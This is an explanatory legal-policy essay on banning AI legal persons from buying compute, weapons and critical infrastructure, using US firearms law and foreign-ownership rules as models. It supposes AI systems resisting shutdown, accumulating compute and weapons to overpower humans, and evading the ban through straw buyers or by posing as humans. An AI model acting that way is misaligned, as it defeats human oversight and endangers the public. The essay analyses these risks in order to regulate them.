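# Barring AI legal persons from acquiring compute, weapons and critical infrastructure

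## What the ban would cover and why it has been suggested

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Human beings have it from birth, and companies, universities and cities have it too. The law treats AI systems as property, and no country appears to have made them legal persons. Some scholars want to give advanced systems this status and allow them to own property and make contracts. An AI system with legal personhood, or an "AI legal person", could also sue and be sued in its own name.

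The proposal to let AI systems own property could let them own dangerous property. Could the law allow them to own other things but bar them from acquiring computing hardware, weapons and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems? Such a rule would be an asset-class ban, which forbids a whole class of persons from acquiring a class of assets, regardless of what any individual buyer has done.

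### Personhood as a bundle

Lawyers often describe personhood as a bundle of capacities, because an entity can have some of them without the others. The corporation shows how they work together. When a haulage company buys a warehouse, the deed is in the company's name. The shareholders own shares, not the warehouse, and a shareholder who takes one of the company's lorries without permission commits theft. A human has to sign the purchase contract, but it binds the company, not the signer. If a customer fails to pay, the company sues. If one of its lorries injures a cyclist, the cyclist sues the company and collects from the company's money.

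The law also grants some rights in the bundle without others. A ten-year-old can own a house but generally cannot sell it alone. A company can own a house, sell it and go to court over it, but it cannot vote or marry. A legislature could divide the bundle further with an asset-class ban, which would let AI systems own property except in the banned classes.

### The case for giving AI systems property

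In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that advanced AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. They base their argument on how a system that plans over long periods and follows incentives would behave under different laws, and set aside whether AI systems can be conscious or suffer.

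Salib and Goldstein worry that humans and AI systems may come into conflict because their goals differ. Suppose a company owns a system whose goals overlap with its own by forty percent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by eighty percent. The company will switch off or reprogram the first system, and the law will allow it to. A system that can foresee this has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

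They argue that some obvious remedies would fail. Threatening the system with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be deleted. Humans would give something up by promising not to switch it off and get nothing in return, so the system has reason to doubt that they would keep the promise. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to hear the case.

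A court can, however, enforce an ordinary bargain. In the paper's example, people who own computers give an AI system some compute (computing power for training or running AI) to use as it likes, and in return the system invents a vaccine for them. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and after enough trades, in the paper's model, the value of continuing to trade exceeds what either side could seize in a fight.

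Contract rights depend on property rights, because an AI system has no reason to work for pay if anyone may confiscate what it earns. The right to sue for injuries also supports contracts, because when one party may destroy the other at will, its offers are closer to threats. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably superfluous. They also observe that nearly every legal system already lets corporations, which are nonhuman agents with goals of their own, make contracts, hold property and sue.

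That comparison is weaker than it looks. A corporation may pursue goals that the public dislikes, but humans make its decisions, and a court can fine or jail them. If an AI legal person acted for itself, there would be no human decision-maker to punish. The argument also depends on the openly stated condition that humans continue to have something worth buying. If human labour loses all value to AI systems once humans have traded away the available resources, the rights protect nobody.

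### The danger they concede

Salib and Goldstein describe two ways an AI system could use its earnings to become a threat. It could make itself more capable by buying data, compute and other inputs to AI research. Or it could buy weapons or influence, as ambitious humans do.

They think the importance of this depends on how strong the system is when it receives its rights. A bank account changes little if humans can easily control the system anyway, and the law makes no difference if the system could defeat humanity with almost no losses. The bad case is a system between these extremes, which still has something to lose from a fight. It accepts the rights, earns money, and spends it on becoming stronger until it has nothing to lose. Humans might have won the early conflict, with heavy losses, but would have no hope of winning the later one.

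The two authors still judge that rights reduce the risk on balance. In their model, a system of middling strength attacks soon if it has no rights, so the worst that rights can do to the timing is delay a war that was coming anyway. This conclusion depends on the model. If conflict without rights is merely possible, and not close to certain, a law that lets a system accumulate resources may create a danger that would never have arisen.

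Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to AI systems' legal rights. The law would keep recognising a system's contracts and property only if the system did not use its wealth to become more able to harm people. One duty would forbid AI systems to improve their own capabilities directly without human oversight, and others would forbid investment in weapons or political influence. They also float a rule against AI systems getting better at certain tasks that humans still do best, so that humans keep something to sell. To make these duties enforceable, the law might require a system to log how much compute each task used and to share copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A system that broke the rules could lose money or access to some kinds of transaction, much as an attorney can lose a licence for misconduct.

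The three-class ban extends their proposal, which does not include a general ban on buying compute or infrastructure. Under the duties they propose, an AI legal person may buy ten thousand accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI) and breaks the law only if it uses them to build a stronger version of itself without supervision. The three-class ban would block the purchase whether the system is well-behaved or dangerous, so nobody would have to find out afterwards what happened inside the data centre.

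The ban is attractive because a seller can, at least in principle, check a buyer's identity, whereas a regulator may struggle to tell self-improvement from ordinary work in a log of computations. However, the ban would also block harmless purchases, including purchases of compute, which the two authors expect AI systems to trade for.

The ban also differs from the paper's list in what it covers. It includes critical infrastructure, which the paper's list does not, and leaves out political influence, although a rich buyer will usually find influence easier to get than missiles. The paper's premises can still support adding infrastructure. It counts disabling a power grid among the catastrophes that a capable system might cause, and in its model an AI system is restrained partly by the harm that humans can still do to it. Humans could do considerably less harm to a system that owned the electricity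 supply.

### The law as it stands

American states that have legislated on AI legal personhood have instead denied it. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and legislators in Ohio, Missouri and Oklahoma have introduced similar bills. These laws settle the legal status of an AI system within the state. They probably do less about a company from elsewhere that is run by AI systems, because states routinely let out-of-state and foreign companies do business and buy property, and the land registry would list the company as the owner.

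Argentina may soon allow companies run by AI agents. President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a reform of company law in May 2026, according to *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026), or in June, according to *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (Ámbito, 2026). The bill would create an "automated company" that can conduct its ordinary business through AI agents, without employees. It would also create a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), ventures whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an entity that could sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders.

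Under the bill, the company would hold the rights, duties and assets, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains, and the AI system would not become a legal person. What is new is how much of its operations the company could hand to software. El Mostrador's September 2026 report, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI itself, which does not fit that structure.

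The scheme keeps humans involved, though accounts differ on how much. The broadcaster CNA reported in July that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee operations. Administrators could let AI make decisions but would have to supervise the outcome, and the company would be liable for damage its systems caused. For the DAO format, Stanciuc lists a human legal representative and a human promoter who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. But computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, cited by iProfesional, read the original text as allowing boards made up of AI agents.

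In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced amendments on this point. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the new wording would require a responsible natural or legal person. If another company can fill that role, the nearest human may be one layer further removed. Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026) describes the same amendments as making the final responsibility of natural persons explicit, which would close that gap.

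By 29 September the bill was on hold in the Senate, Infobae reported, and the ordinary session was due to end on 30 November. Meanwhile, the government has introduced other parts of the reform through a resolution of its companies inspectorate. Ámbito reports that companies may now combine unrelated lawful activities and accept crypto-assets as capital.

### The case for refusing personhood

Some critics of the Argentine bill oppose any legal personality for AI. Oscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, told the news agency EFE, in a report El Mostrador carried, that giving it to an autonomous AI is irresponsible, dangerous and perhaps the last idea humanity will have.

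Other critics raise legal questions about accountability. Pablo Serdán, an attorney who specialises in AI and corporate power, asked in the same report how a court could establish malice or negligence in algorithms that have no will. He doubts that naming a responsible human solves this, since nobody can fully audit what happened inside the system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also warned that too much power for AI may reduce corporate accountability, CNA reported. Some critics object to the bill's drafting. The academic proposal behind it, by the entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman, included oversight bodies, insurance, an off switch and a human committee with joint liability. The bill does not specify them, according to El Mostrador.

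Another argument is that AI rights may be hard to reverse. Once AI systems contract, own property and litigate as a part of everyday life, people may find it very hard to agree to end the arrangement. Salib and Goldstein call this the best argument they can think of against granting rights too soon. They reply that a failed takeover or some comparable horror would unite humans quickly, and they would rather grant rights too early than too late. Their reply covers sudden events but does little to address slow accumulation, in which a system buys a bit more each year and no single event frightens anyone.

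Refusing AI systems legal personhood is also the simplest asset ban available, because a system that can own nothing cannot own a data centre, and no official has to decide which chips count as compute. The main argument against refusal is that a court cannot take property from a system that has none. Salib and Goldstein argue that rules that work by holding humans responsible will also fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. This objection is weak as long as every AI system has an owner with money and an address, but it would be strong for a system that had escaped its owner's control.

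Refusing AI systems legal personhood does not determine who runs existing companies. An AI system with no legal status may still choose what a company buys if the humans in charge let it.

### Owning, controlling and using

Ownership is legal title to an asset, which includes the right to sell it and to exclude others from it. Control is the power to decide how an asset or company operates, with or without title. Use means benefiting from the asset, briefly or for years, on terms the owner allows. One person usually owns, controls and uses a bicycle, but large assets tend to have different owners, operators and users. For example, an investment fund may own a data centre that a specialist firm operates, while hundreds of customers run programs there.

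An Argentine automated company would own its assets, software could make most of the daily decisions, and a human administrator would supervise. A law that only forbade AI systems to own accelerators would not cover the company's purchases, since the buyer is not an AI system. Nor would it cover the vaccine bargain that Salib and Goldstein imagine, in which the AI system gets time on computers that humans still own.

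Most of the danger comes from controlling and using these assets rather than from owning them. A program trains as well on rented chips as on bought ones. An armed drone follows the commands it receives, whoever bought it, and a substation responds to any person or program logged in to its control system. Ownership adds permanence because no landlord can end the owner's access, and it lets the owner keep others out. A ban on acquiring assets would therefore deny AI legal persons secure, lasting possession but still allow temporary possession, unless its drafters extended it to leases, operating contracts and companies that an AI system directs under a human's name. Each extension would require sellers and officials to investigate more than the buyer's name.

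## United States firearms law: a ban on a class of buyers

American law has barred certain classes of people from having guns since the Gun Control Act of 1968. Congress and the courts have since had to deal with evasions that a ban on selling compute to AI legal persons would also face, such as having an eligible friend make the purchase or buying the item in parts.

### Who may not have a gun

Section 922 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Unlawful acts*, names nine classes of prohibited persons in its subsection (g). The best known is people with a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, usually called felons. The others are:

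- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs, and addicts
- people with a formal finding of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution
- foreigners who are in the country illegally or, with exceptions, on a temporary visa
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- former citizens who renounced their citizenship
- people under certain court orders that protect a partner or child
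- people with a misdemeanour conviction for domestic violence

A prohibited person may not ship, transport, possess or receive a firearm or ammunition. Because possession is itself an offence, the ban applies whether the person bought the gun, inherited it or rented it at a shooting range. The ban is narrower for people under indictment, who may keep the guns they already have but may not receive more.

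Subsection (h) makes it an offence for anyone who knowingly works for a prohibited person to receive, possess or transport a gun in the course of that job. A felon therefore cannot get round the ban by hiring an armed bodyguard.

Most of these classes depend on what a person did or what a court decided about them, whereas a ban on AI legal persons would depend only on what the buyer is. The closest matches in firearms law are the rule for temporary visitors and the age limits, which stop dealers from selling a rifle to anyone under eighteen or a handgun to anyone under twenty-one. A dealer can check a birth date on a driving licence without judging whether a particular nineteen-year-old is dangerous.

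### The check at the counter

Subsection (d) makes it an offence to sell or give someone a gun while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that they are a prohibited person. The rule originally applied only to licensed dealers. Congress extended it to private sellers in 1986, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Abramski v. United States* (2014). But federal law does not require private sellers to run background checks, and a seller who asks no questions will seldom have reasonable cause to believe that the buyer is prohibited.

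Licensed dealers have to do much more. The buyer must normally come to the shop in person, show photo identification and fill in Form 4473 from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), stating whether any of the listed disqualifying facts apply. The dealer then contacts the national background check system, which searches government records for the buyer's name. If it finds nothing, it issues a number for the transaction and the dealer can hand over the gun. If three business days pass without an answer, the dealer may hand it over anyway. For buyers under twenty-one with a possible juvenile record, the wait can be ten business days.

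Subsection (a)(6) makes it a crime to deceive a dealer about any fact that affects whether the sale is lawful. This matters most for facts that no database holds, because the dealer then depends on the buyer's answer. Court records show felony convictions, for example, but usually not that someone smokes marijuana every other day.

The dealer keeps the buyer's details, which police can use to trace a gun found at a crime scene. The federal government has no general register of gun owners. The background check system must destroy its records of an approved sale, except for the transaction number and the date it was assigned.

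Companies can also buy guns. The dealer records the company's identity and places of business instead of the name, age and home address required of an individual. Because a company can't be matched to a photo ID, an officer fills in the form with their own details and undergoes the background check. An AI legal person could buy guns in the same way, through a human representative with a clean record, unless the form also required the representative to state what kind of entity they were acting for.

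### Buying for someone else

In a straw purchase, an eligible buyer buys a gun on behalf of someone else and hides this from the seller. The leading case is unusual because both the buyer and the man he bought for could lawfully have bought the gun. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. The uncle sent him a cheque for $400. At the shop, Abramski ticked the box declaring that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and later gave his uncle the pistol.

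Abramski argued that federal law applies only to the person at the counter. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading because the dealer would then be checking the wrong person, and any felon could evade the check by paying a stranger to buy the gun. It held that the "person" in the statute is the one who pays for the gun and is meant to end up with it.

The Court upheld Abramski's conviction even though his uncle had a clean record. It would not let a straw buyer decide who is eligible, because only the dealer has access to the database. Eligible people can also have reasons to keep a purchase out of the records. The opinion mentions a man who could lawfully buy guns but used straw buyers to build a secret arsenal for an attack on the federal government.

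A genuine gift remains legal, and the form says so. A buyer may also resell a gun privately later if there is no reason to think the new buyer is prohibited. These differ from a straw purchase in whose money paid for the gun and what the parties agreed beforehand, neither of which the dealer can see. Agents learned of Abramski's arrangement from a receipt they found while searching his home over a different crime.

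In June 2022 Congress created two further offences. Section 932, in the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023), forbids buying a gun for someone whom the buyer knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is a prohibited person or plans to use it in a serious crime. The maximum sentence is fifteen years, or twenty-five if the buyer has reason to know that the gun will be used in a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking. Section 933, in *Trafficking in firearms* (2023), covers people who pass guns to recipients who would commit a felony by having them, and recipients who know or should know this. Its maximum sentence is also fifteen years.

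Buying a pistol for an eligible uncle who means no harm breaks neither of these. The older offence of lying to the dealer is easier to prove in one respect, because prosecutors need to show only that the straw purchaser lied about who the real buyer was, not what the purchaser knew or believed about that buyer.

### Controlling a gun in someone else's hands

Border Patrol agent Tony Henderson handed over his guns to get bail and later pleaded guilty to distributing marijuana. As a felon, he could not take the guns back, so he asked the FBI to transfer them to a friend who had agreed to buy them. The FBI refused, saying the transfer would amount to "constructive possession".

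In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this went too far. Subsection (g) forbids a felon to possess guns, but not to own them. A person has actual possession of a gun by holding it or otherwise having direct physical control of it, and constructive possession by having the power and the intent to control a gun that someone else is keeping. A felon who leaves his guns with his brother, and can still tell him what to do with them, therefore possesses them. But Henderson could sell his guns to a friend as long as he would have no say in their use afterwards. A judge may ask the recipient to promise that the felon will have no such say, and refuse the transfer if the promise is not credible, as a Montana court did with one felon's parents.

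Firearms law thus bans control but allows bare title. A rule that barred AI systems only from owning accelerators would do almost the reverse. *Abramski* would help against an AI legal person that paid a human to order chips in the human's name. It would not help against an Argentine automated company whose software decides what to buy. That company pays with its own money and keeps the chips, so there is no hidden buyer.

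The *Henderson* test could reach the automated company if the law counted a system that decides how the chips are used as possessing them. But a carelessly drafted rule would also catch an ordinary business that uses scheduling software to decide which job runs on which server. Drafters would have to say how much human supervision exempts a company from the ban, and whether an administrator who approves everything the software proposes counts as supervising it. Intent would also be hard to establish, because a jury can infer what a felon intended from what he told his brother but has no settled way to do this for software. A rule for AI systems would therefore do better to rely on power alone.

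*Henderson* also suggests what to do when an AI legal person comes to own barred assets by accident, for instance when a bankrupt customer pays its debts in servers. The AI legal person could sell the servers to an independent buyer and keep the money, without gaining control of them.

### Kits and unfinished parts

A ban on a product needs a rule about its parts. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. Vanderstok, et al* (2025), the Gun Control Act defines a firearm as a weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by an explosive. The definition also covers "the frame or receiver", the part that houses the firing mechanism. Because that part legally counts as a firearm, a dealer who sells it alone has to run a background check, but dealers can generally sell barrels and triggers without one.

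Some firms sold gun kits with an almost finished frame, which the buyer could complete at home with a drill. These home-made guns often had no serial number and became known as ghost guns. ATF responded in 2022 with a rule covering kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working weapon. The rule also covers "partially complete, disassembled, or nonfunctional" frames and receivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

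The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The challengers had argued that the statute covers only finished frames and receivers, and never parts kits. The Court pointed to Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which included every component needed to build a gun. It upheld the rule because the statute plainly covers some kits and some unfinished frames. The Court accepted that other products may be too far from finished to count, and left the exact line for later cases.

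In a compute ban, the accelerator would be the regulated part, as the frame is in firearms law. A ban that named only complete servers would fail, because a buyer could order the boards, memory and racks separately and have someone assemble them. A ban on accelerators would be harder to avoid than the rule on frames, because people can finish a half-made frame at home with a drill, but not a half-made chip.

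Quantity matters more for compute than for guns. A single pistol is dangerous, but a single accelerator gives an AI system little that it could not get elsewhere. Ten thousand might let it train a successor. If the ban applied only to purchases above a certain size, a buyer could evade it by splitting an order between sellers, unless someone totaled the purchases. Firearms law partly addresses this problem by requiring dealers to report anyone who buys multiple handguns within five days, but each dealer sees only its own sales.

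### How broad a class can be

The ban on gun possession by drug users has recently faced a constitutional challenge. During a search of his home, Ali Hemani handed over a gun and told officers that he used marijuana about every other day. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a firearm as an unlawful drug user, a felony that carries up to fifteen years in prison (Dixon, 2026, *Case Summary*). The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed a decision in his favour in *United States v. Hemani* (2026).

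The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. Since 2022 the government has had to defend a gun law by showing that it fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The government compared the drug-user ban to old laws against habitual drunkards. Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, replied that those laws generally dealt with people who drank until they could not manage their own affairs, and generally gave them some hearing first. As the government read it, the modern ban covered anyone who regularly used any controlled drug, in any amount, including a student who takes a friend's Adderall before exams.

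The narrow ruling does not affect prosecutions of addicts or of people who are intoxicated at the time, and prosecutors may still be able to show that a particular user or drug is dangerous. Two years earlier, in *United States v. Rahimi*, the Court had upheld the gun ban for people under domestic violence restraining orders. A judge had already found that the individual was a threat, and the ban lasted only as long as the order did.

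A ban on every AI legal person would be broader than the rule that failed in *Hemani*, because it would apply without a court assessing the individual system and would never expire. But *Hemani* rests on the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The Constitution has no similar right to buy accelerators, and an AI legal person would probably begin with only the rights a legislature had granted it. The case would matter for the weapons part of the ban if a court ever counted AI systems among "the people" whom the Second Amendment protects, which seems unlikely.

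The class of drug users is also hard to administer, because people can enter or leave it from one month to the next, usually without any record. An AI system's legal personhood, by contrast, could begin and end with an entry in a register.

### How well the ban works

In 2016 the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked American prisoners who had a gun during their offence where they got it. About 10 percent got it from a shop or other retail source, some 43 percent on the street or from an underground market, and about a quarter from a friend or relative or as a gift. The figures suggest that most armed offenders get their guns outside shops and other retail sources. They cannot show how many people gave up after a dealer refused them, because the question went only to prisoners who had a gun.

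Few people who fail the check face prosecution. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that federal checks had led to about 112,000 refusals in fiscal year 2017. ATF referred about 12,700 of these for investigation, and federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases by June 2018. Some refusals are mistakes, but a felon who lies on the form usually faces no penalty beyond the refused sale.

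Prosecutors use the rest of the statute far more. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, lists 7,238 convictions under section 922 for fiscal year 2026, though the count appears to run only to March. The section covers many offences, but the contrast suggests that most cases begin when police find a gun on someone barred from having one. The same approach would be harder with compute because, although a large data centre is difficult to hide, a police officer cannot tell by looking at it who controls the programs inside.

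Studies disagree about whether background checks save lives, and the type of check seems to matter. In 1991 California extended background checks to nearly all gun sales, including private ones, and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) compared California with a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble it, and found no change in gun homicides or suicides over the following decade.

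Purchase permits look more promising. Under a permit system, the buyer applies to the authorities before going to any seller. McCourt and colleagues (2020), using the same kind of comparison, estimated that Connecticut's permit law lowered gun homicides by about 28 percent and that Missouri's repeal of its permit law raised them by about 47 percent. Each estimate comes from one state where other things were also changing, so the exact sizes are very uncertain. But permits are plausibly more effective than a check in the shop, because a straw buyer who is willing to lie to a shop assistant may not be willing to apply to the police in person.

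### Identifying an AI buyer

A background check requires the buyer's identity and a list to check it against. If AI systems could become legal persons only by registering, as companies do, the register could serve as that list, because it would include every AI legal person from its first day.

To apply an asset-class ban, a seller would only need to know that the buyer is an AI system of some kind. Officials may struggle to say whether two AI systems are the same person, because a model can run as thousands of copies and its developer can retrain it overnight. They would have to answer that question to decide who owes a debt, but not to enforce the ban.

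The register would catch only AI systems that buy under their own names. It would not list an AI system with no legal status that places orders through a human's account, or a company whose managers do whatever its software recommends. In the gun system, a sale can go ahead if the buyer's name matches no record, or if the check is still unfinished after three business days. If the AI register used the same default, an AI system could avoid the ban by staying off the register.

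Digital identifiers could close part of this gap. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to individual running instances of AI systems, so that anyone dealing with an instance can look up information about it. A chip seller's website could then recognise an AI agent and refuse its order, but only if the agent presents its identifier. An agent that fills in an ordinary web form with a human's name and credit card looks like a human customer.

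The alternative is to make the buyer prove that it is allowed to buy. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler and colleagues, describes a digital credential that shows its holder is human without revealing who they are. If sellers of accelerators sold only to credential holders and verified companies, an unregistered AI system would fail the check by default. This resembles a purchase permit more than a background check. It would inconvenience someone buying one graphics card, but a customer ordering thousands of accelerators can wait a few weeks for approval.

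People can lend or sell their credentials, though, so straw purchases would still be possible. Most large orders also come from companies, and proof that the signer is human is weak evidence of who runs the business. The seller would have to ask who directs the company, and the buyer could obscure this by ordering through other companies, as people under economic sanctions do.

In the few cases where firearms law lets a dealer sell to a buyer who does not come to the shop, the buyer must send the dealer a sworn statement of eligibility. The dealer forwards it to the buyer's local police chief, then waits at least another seven days before delivering the gun. A compute seller could require a similar statement from a named human, saying who will control the hardware. The statement could still be false, but prosecutors would then have someone to charge.

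### Who can be punished

A human straw buyer risks up to fifteen years in prison. An AI system cannot go to prison, but the law could penalize it by taking property it owns. The U.S. Code already requires people convicted of straw purchasing or trafficking to forfeit the proceeds, and a court could take an AI legal person's money and chips in the same way. If the system had already used the chips to train a stronger model, however, seizing them would not undo the training, and a copy of the model might be running elsewhere.

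The law would therefore have to rely largely on deterring humans, who may not know whom they are working for. An AI system could hire a purchasing agent by email, pose as a manager and pay by bank transfer. If the agent had no reason to suspect anything, an offence modelled on section 932 would not apply. An offence of lying to the seller would cover an agent who claimed to be the real buyer, but not one who honestly named an ordinary-looking company. The law could require the signer to meet the human in charge before placing a large order, but this would place some burden on every legitimate business that buys compute.

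Some people would knowingly buy for an AI if the fee were large enough. An order for accelerators can be worth many millions of dollars, so the fee could be much larger than what a straw buyer gets for a pistol. A long maximum sentence will not deter a well-paid accomplice if prosecutors bring as few cases as they do against people who lie to gun dealers.

The rule on employees may be more useful here than the rules on buyers. Human technicians still do most of the work of unloading servers, connecting them to power and replacing failed parts. A law modelled on subsection (h) would make it a crime to do this work knowingly for an AI legal person. A straw buyer may be involved for only a few minutes, but technicians return week after week and have time to notice that nobody has ever met their employer. Because the crime would require knowledge, they would still escape liability if the system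 convincingly posed as a human, and a technician who suspected the truth would have a reason not to ask.

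## Foreign-ownership limits on broadcasters, reactors and airlines

Most large orders for AI chips come from companies, which can have thousands of owners. A ban on AI buyers therefore needs a rule for whether a company may buy chips if an AI legal person owns some of its shares. American law has dealt with a similar problem for decades by limiting how much of a broadcaster, nuclear reactor or airline foreigners may own. It measures ownership differently in each industry.

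### Three ways to measure a foreign stake

Section 310 of title 47 of the U.S. Code bars foreign governments, foreign citizens and companies organised under foreign law from holding a broadcast licence. Foreigners may own up to one-fifth of the shares of an American company that holds a licence, and up to one-fourth of an American parent company that controls the licence holder.

The second limit is less strict because it applies only if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that refusing the licence would serve the public interest. The FCC therefore treats 25 percent as a benchmark and can let foreigners own up to 100 percent of the parent, even though they may not directly own more than 20 percent of the licence holder. A 2013 FCC ruling confirmed that this discretion covers broadcasters.

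FCC rules count equity (a share in the company's value) separately from votes. A parent company needs approval if foreigners hold more than 25 percent of either, directly or through other companies. Both statutory limits were still in place in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *License Ownership Restrictions*. In May 2025 the FCC also proposed requiring licence holders to certify whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them.

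The Atomic Energy Act forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license a reactor to a company that it knows or has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners, but the Act sets no percentage limit. An applicant with foreign shareholders can offer a negation action plan, which is a plan to keep them out of sensitive decisions, for instance by giving American directors the final say on nuclear safety. Congress loosened the rule in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which lets the NRC license applicants from India and from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, if it finds that this would not endanger national security or public health and safety.

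Only a US citizen may run an American airline. The US Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006), a proposed ruling on the airline Virgin America, explains when a company counts as a citizen. The company must be incorporated under American law. Its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers must be citizens, and citizens must hold at least 75 percent of the votes. Citizens must also have "actual control". The Department judges this by examining the company's finances and operations as a whole to see whether a foreigner has a substantial ability to influence it.

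The broadcasting and reactor laws list who is excluded, and an AI legal person created under the law of an American state would probably escape both because it is neither a foreign citizen nor a foreign company. Airline law instead lists who qualifies as a citizen, so unless Congress added AI legal persons to that list, any voting shares they held would count towards the 25 percent that non-citizens may hold.

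### How stakes multiply through a chain

Suppose an AI legal person owns 40 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a data-centre operator. Its indirect stake in the operator is 20 percent (0.4 × 0.5). If it also owns 5 percent of the operator directly, its total stake is 25 percent. A 20 percent cap would allow the indirect stake alone but not the two together.

Multiplying the ownership stakes in a chain of companies shows roughly how much of the operator's profit would reach the investor, but it can badly understate the investor's power. Suppose the AI legal person owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 51 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of the operator. The product is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 percent. Yet the AI legal person can choose A's board, which can choose B's, which can choose the operator's.

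The FCC's rules address this by treating any link of 50 percent or more as 100 percent when counting votes, though they still multiply equity stakes all the way down the chain. In the chain of 51 percent stakes, the AI legal person would have all of the operator's votes. In the earlier example, its indirect stake would carry 40 percent of the votes instead of 20. Sanctions law uses a simpler 50 percent rule.

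A cap also has to apply to the combined holdings of everyone it restricts. The FCC adds foreigners' holdings together, so five foreigners with 10 percent each count as holding 50 percent. Combining holdings matters even more for AI systems, because they can be copied. If each AI legal person could own 25 percent of a company, four copies of one system could own all of it.

### Calvert Cliffs 3: one foreign owner

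In July 2007 UniStar, then a 50:50 joint venture between the French electricity company EDF and the American company Constellation Energy, applied to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The burden of securing federal loan guarantees became too much for Constellation, according to World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence*, and EDF bought Constellation's share in October 2010. The French state owned 85 percent of EDF, so its indirect stake in UniStar rose from 42.5 to 85 percent while the application was pending.

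Environmental groups argued that the reactor would be under foreign ownership and control, and the NRC's staff agreed. Earth Track's *NRC* quotes the staff's reasons: EDF owned all of UniStar and had the power to control it, and UniStar's negation action plan did not resolve either problem.

Three administrative judges then ruled against UniStar without a full hearing in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012). They held that the NRC could not grant the licence while EDF owned the whole company. The NRC's *Order (Terminating the Adjudicatory Proceeding)* (2012) closed the case that November. UniStar asked the NRC's commissioners to review the ruling, and they declined in March 2013.

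The staff reasoned from what EDF could do, and did not need evidence that EDF had ever overruled an American manager or that France meant any harm. The rule therefore depends only on the owner's power, as a rule for AI legal persons should. A negation plan is weak protection against a sole owner, who can usually replace the directors whose job is to resist the owner's control. A company wholly owned by an AI legal person could have an entirely human board and still be under its owner's control.

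The change of ownership in 2010 also shows a gap in any rule that applies only at the time of purchase. A human-owned company could buy ten thousand accelerators and sell itself to an AI legal person the following month. The same company would still own the accelerators, so the rule would not apply. Section 310 avoids this by covering licence holders as well as applicants. A compute ban would also need to cover possession, much as firearms law does.

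Since France belongs to the OECD, a similar application today would depend on whether the NRC found a danger to security or safety. Congress had come to see some foreign owners as less worrying than others. Congress could make a similar distinction among AI legal persons, but only if officials could reliably tell which ones were safe.

### Virgin America: control without a majority

When Virgin America applied for its licence in December 2005, its structure matched the numerical limits almost exactly. VAI Partners, an American investment company, had 75 percent of the votes, and British holders had the other 25 percent. Americans filled two-thirds of the voting seats on the board, six of nine. The airline had no president, but its chief executive, Frederick Reid, was American.

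Votes were not proportional to shares. Frances Farrow, a British citizen who ran the Virgin Group's American arm, held 100 shares that carried 154,543 votes, or 13.6 percent of the total. The British holders together had about 11 percent of the shares issued by then, so a cap on shares alone would have missed more than half of their voting power.

The ownership of VAI was harder to trace. Delta Air Lines, which opposed the application, pointed out that much of VAI's money appeared to come from funds in the Cayman Islands. The funds had declared themselves American for tax purposes, but aviation law defines American status differently. Even a small foreign interest in them would have mattered because the British holders had already used up the 25 percent allowance. Two companies called Cyrus together owned about 47 percent of VAI. If foreigners had owned a tenth of that holding, the total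 foreign share would have risen by 0.10 × 0.47 × 0.75, or about 3.5 percentage points.

In December 2006 the US Department of Transportation proposed to refuse the licence. It tentatively found that citizens held less than 75 percent of the total equity and that Richard Branson and his Virgin Group actually controlled the airline. The department also considered ties other than shares. Branson had personally hired Reid before any American investor joined, which made Reid beholden to him, according to AviationPros' *Virgin America Gets No-Go from DOT*. The Virgin brand licence also restricted the American managers.

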